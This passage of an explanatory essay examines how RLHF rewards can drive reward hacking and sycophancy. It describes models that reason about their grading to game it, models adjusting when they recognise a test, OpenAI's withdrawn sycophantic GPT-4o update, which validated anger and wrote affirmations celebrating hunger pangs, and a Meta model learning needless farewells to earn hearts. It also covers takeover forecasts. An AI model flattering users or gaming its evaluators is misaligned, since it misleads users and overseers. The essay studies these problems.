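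Raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on its argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. A developer who judged these models by approval would have preferred the ones trained to persuade. This is the clearest example in these studies of circular evaluation leading to the choice of a worse model.

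A reward based on checkable answers is only as reliable as the check. Whether a program passes two easy tests can be verified, but training on that result produced programs that passed those tests and failed others. A program is less likely to pass the full set of 34 tests by accident, but it could pass them all and still fail on a case nobody included. On reading questions with only two options, a model that guesses will earn the reward half the time, and training will also reward any bad reasoning that led to a lucky guess.

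More capable models may find such gaps deliberately. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, models used to find ways to cheat by trying things at random, but recent ones often reason about how they are being graded and act to get a high score. If so, a hidden test prevents cheating only as long as the model can't guess what is in it.

Many of the tasks for which developers adopted RLHF have no correct answer to check against, so their reward will still depend on somebody's judgement.

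### Whether supervision can keep up

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, thinks these problems could become catastrophic. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. If development continues as fast as possible, the risk is "something like a coin flip", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*.

According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and the lectures' host, Geoffrey Hinton, believe that RLHF gives AI an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people. Christiano also said that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This would be the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues thought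 their 2022 models were too weak to produce.

The forecast also depends on how soon AI far exceeds human ability and on whether governments slow it down. Experiments on raters can't settle either question, but they are more relevant to what Christiano expects from better grading. In an interview later that month, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

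In the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that more powerful training makes reward hacking worse, but doubted that it creates a fundamentally different problem. If that is right, developers can keep improving their existing remedies. That is a reason for hope, but not a prediction that supervision will keep pace.

Hosking and colleagues suggest that selecting trained, well-motivated raters would partly solve the problem. Wen's raters fit that description fairly well but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Careful recruitment alone therefore does not seem to be enough for difficult tasks with short time limits.

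Work on critiques offers the best evidence for optimism. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and that on most tasks they were better at criticising their own outputs, even though those outputs were harder to fault. If this continues, the help raters get will improve along with the models they judge. But the results also suggest that models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out. To find out whether supervision is keeping pace, researchers could measure how many wrong answers raters accept from each new generation of models, with and without model-written critiques.

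## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Wen's and Liang's teams recruited people to judge answers. A company that runs a chatbot can also collect judgements from its users, who supply far more. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on a new reward based on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

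Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the cost of the truth or their own interests, so agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Flattery is its mildest form. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, ChatGPT wrote them.

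### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

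According to OpenAI's longer account, the company trains its models against several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

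Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4 points. The honest answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training makes it more common. Removing any one change would prevent this, so no single change is the sole cause.

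OpenAI did not establish how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs reward or a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. OpenAI could have separated the causes by training versions of the update that each left out one change and comparing how sycophantic they were.

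### Why the user trial looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but no test in its release process measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

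The A/B test was a circular evaluation. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model, and training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will also do better in the test. A new group of users couldn't expose a preference that most users shared, just as the new raters for InstructGPT couldn't expose one that most raters shared.

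The expert testers applied a different standard. Their unease was vague, but it was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' immediate approval or on tests designed to detect other faults.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat problems of personality and honesty as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests looked good. These changes address the circularity by adding other kinds of judgement. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. That will help only if the volunteers describe what is wrong, since their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have the same weakness as other users' ratings.

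### Flattery and correction in 2023

Researchers had linked human feedback to sycophancy well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or solution when the user claimed to like it. They also tended to back down when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

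To test whether people's choices encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts people's choices from these features. It correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of new pairs, almost as accurate as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

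A more direct test used 266 misconceptions. For each one, the researchers compared a convincing answer that agreed with the user against two corrections, one without reasons and one that explained why the user was wrong. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the correction without reasons 95% of the time. That comparison was uneven, because the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 candidates. The model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but in the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

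Crowdworkers similarly tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors probably came from persuasion rather than flattery. Both can influence ChatGPT users when they rate praise of their own ideas.

Sharma and colleagues also had the preference model choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer it chose was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which always chose a truthful answer when one was available, would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time.

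Optimisation didn't always increase sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes became more common. But best-of-n selection with the same preference model made an ordinary assistant less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers.

### Training on users' hearts

OpenAI published no figures from its A/B test, but Meta did for a similar experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed in how much weight this prediction had. Users sent each version at least a million prompts:

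| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model predicted users' hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Training against it also earned more real hearts, so reward-model error can't be the main problem. The remaining question is whether hearts were a good measure of the chatbot's quality.

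The lower helpfulness scores came from another reward model, trained on hired annotators' choices, so they show that users and annotators wanted different things, but not who was right. The farewells are clearer evidence. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, and in one conversation it said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because ending a conversation early doesn't make it more satisfying.

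But farewells account for little of the increase. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2 more answers out of 100. Even if each of these was twice as likely to earn a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%, not 28%. Answer length barely changed, so it explains little of the increase either. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. In a friendly chat, cheerfulness may be what a user wants. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so where accuracy matters, its score would do little to discourage answers that were cheerful but wrong.

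### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers to a prompt endorse the user's mistake, and the reward model scores each of these 0.2 points above every correction. Under a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises the share from 10% to 45%. If the corrections score 0.2 points higher instead, the share falls to 1.5%. If the starting model never endorses the mistake, the share stays at zero under either scoring.

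When rewards vary within each group, the comparison is between the average of e^(reward/β) for agreeing answers and for corrections, where β is the penalty's weight. If the penalty is weak, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate, as the rare answer did in Gans's example.

The reward can favour correction even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, which one the reward favours depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement, taken over pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correction. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall. The log-odds are +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly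 negative and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues then took prompts containing a user's mistake and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

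The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs come from exactly such people. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some relevant evidence. They used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user:

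| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

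The last column fits the conjecture, since the gap is largest where real users judged answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, which could also explain the larger gap.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, because it is frequently largest when the user is right. This is evidence against the idea that raters simply like being agreed with, but it doesn't show that the data are harmless. The researchers didn't train a model on them, and reward models can exaggerate weak tendencies, as they did with length. A model may also learn from many correct users that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong. Automatic judges can also reinforce agreement if their instructions define a value such as supportiveness as validating the user's views.

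Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. They measured whether a user's claim changed a model's answer and how far it shifted the model's odds between its own answer and the suggested one. A claim may shift a confident model's odds as much as an unsure model's and still not change its answer, because that answer started with a large lead.

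Even the base models, which had only learned to predict text, shifted towards claims in the prompt, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But the base models that the researchers could test in conversation mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often. Even among the answers they held most firmly, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52%. In the Tülu-3 family, this problem was worst after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the results show that preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how developers do it.

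### Rates in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models released between 2024 and early 2026 on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average rate was 34.2% with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% with users who seemed open to it. The lowest rate shows that developers can nearly eliminate this kind of sycophancy on such a test, but the test doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

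The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's uncertainty about the role of memory. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Stored information about users can therefore make sycophancy worse, although this doesn't show that it did so in the April update.

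*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of cases. A model with no tendency to side with the writer would probably not contradict the votes half the time, even though Reddit votes aren't a perfect moral standard.

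### What sycophancy does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic or a more critical answer. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In this second experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

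In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two chatbots by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one. However, nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so that experiment shows that the chatbot changed people's judgement but not that it made it worse.

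Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, automatically analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received more thumbs-up than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

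The higher approval is only a correlation. Risky conversations were more often about relationships or health, and people may rate such conversations more generously whatever the chatbot writes. Sharma and colleagues also note that some people may want to defer to an AI system. Still, an average approval rate would be a poor way to detect these harms. If they occurred in one conversation in a thousand, the average would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point even if all the affected users disapproved, and users in the risky conversations tended to approve.

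### What users' approval can show

Users' approval is still legitimate evidence of what serves them. Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. Users know what they wanted from an answer and can often see at once whether they got it. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day isn't wrong to prefer a kind reply to a critical one. OpenAI also considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also helped expose the problems with the April update by complaining about it. Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint can draw on several conversations and explain what is wrong.

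Immediate approval is most reliable when the user can check the answer before rating it, for example by running code. When the consequences come later, it can differ from considered approval, which users would give after seeing the results and thinking them over. In Liang's simulated shop, ratings fell once customers learned what they had bought. The two can also differ when the effect builds up over time. One compliment is pleasant, but if a chatbot praises every idea, its praise doesn't help the user tell good ideas from bad ones.

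Considered approval can also fail if the answer changes how the user later judges it. If advice makes people surer that they were right in a quarrel, they may never apologise, and so never learn what an apology would have achieved. They might still approve of the advice a year later.

This makes it hard for OpenAI to keep the promise in its first post to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The easiest long-term measure is whether users come back. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to be active in their second week. But Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so relying on return visits could also reward sycophancy. A better trial would randomly assign users to the old or new model and ask them weeks later what they did with its advice and how it turned out. It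 would also need separate checks on the advice, because some users would never discover that it was wrong.
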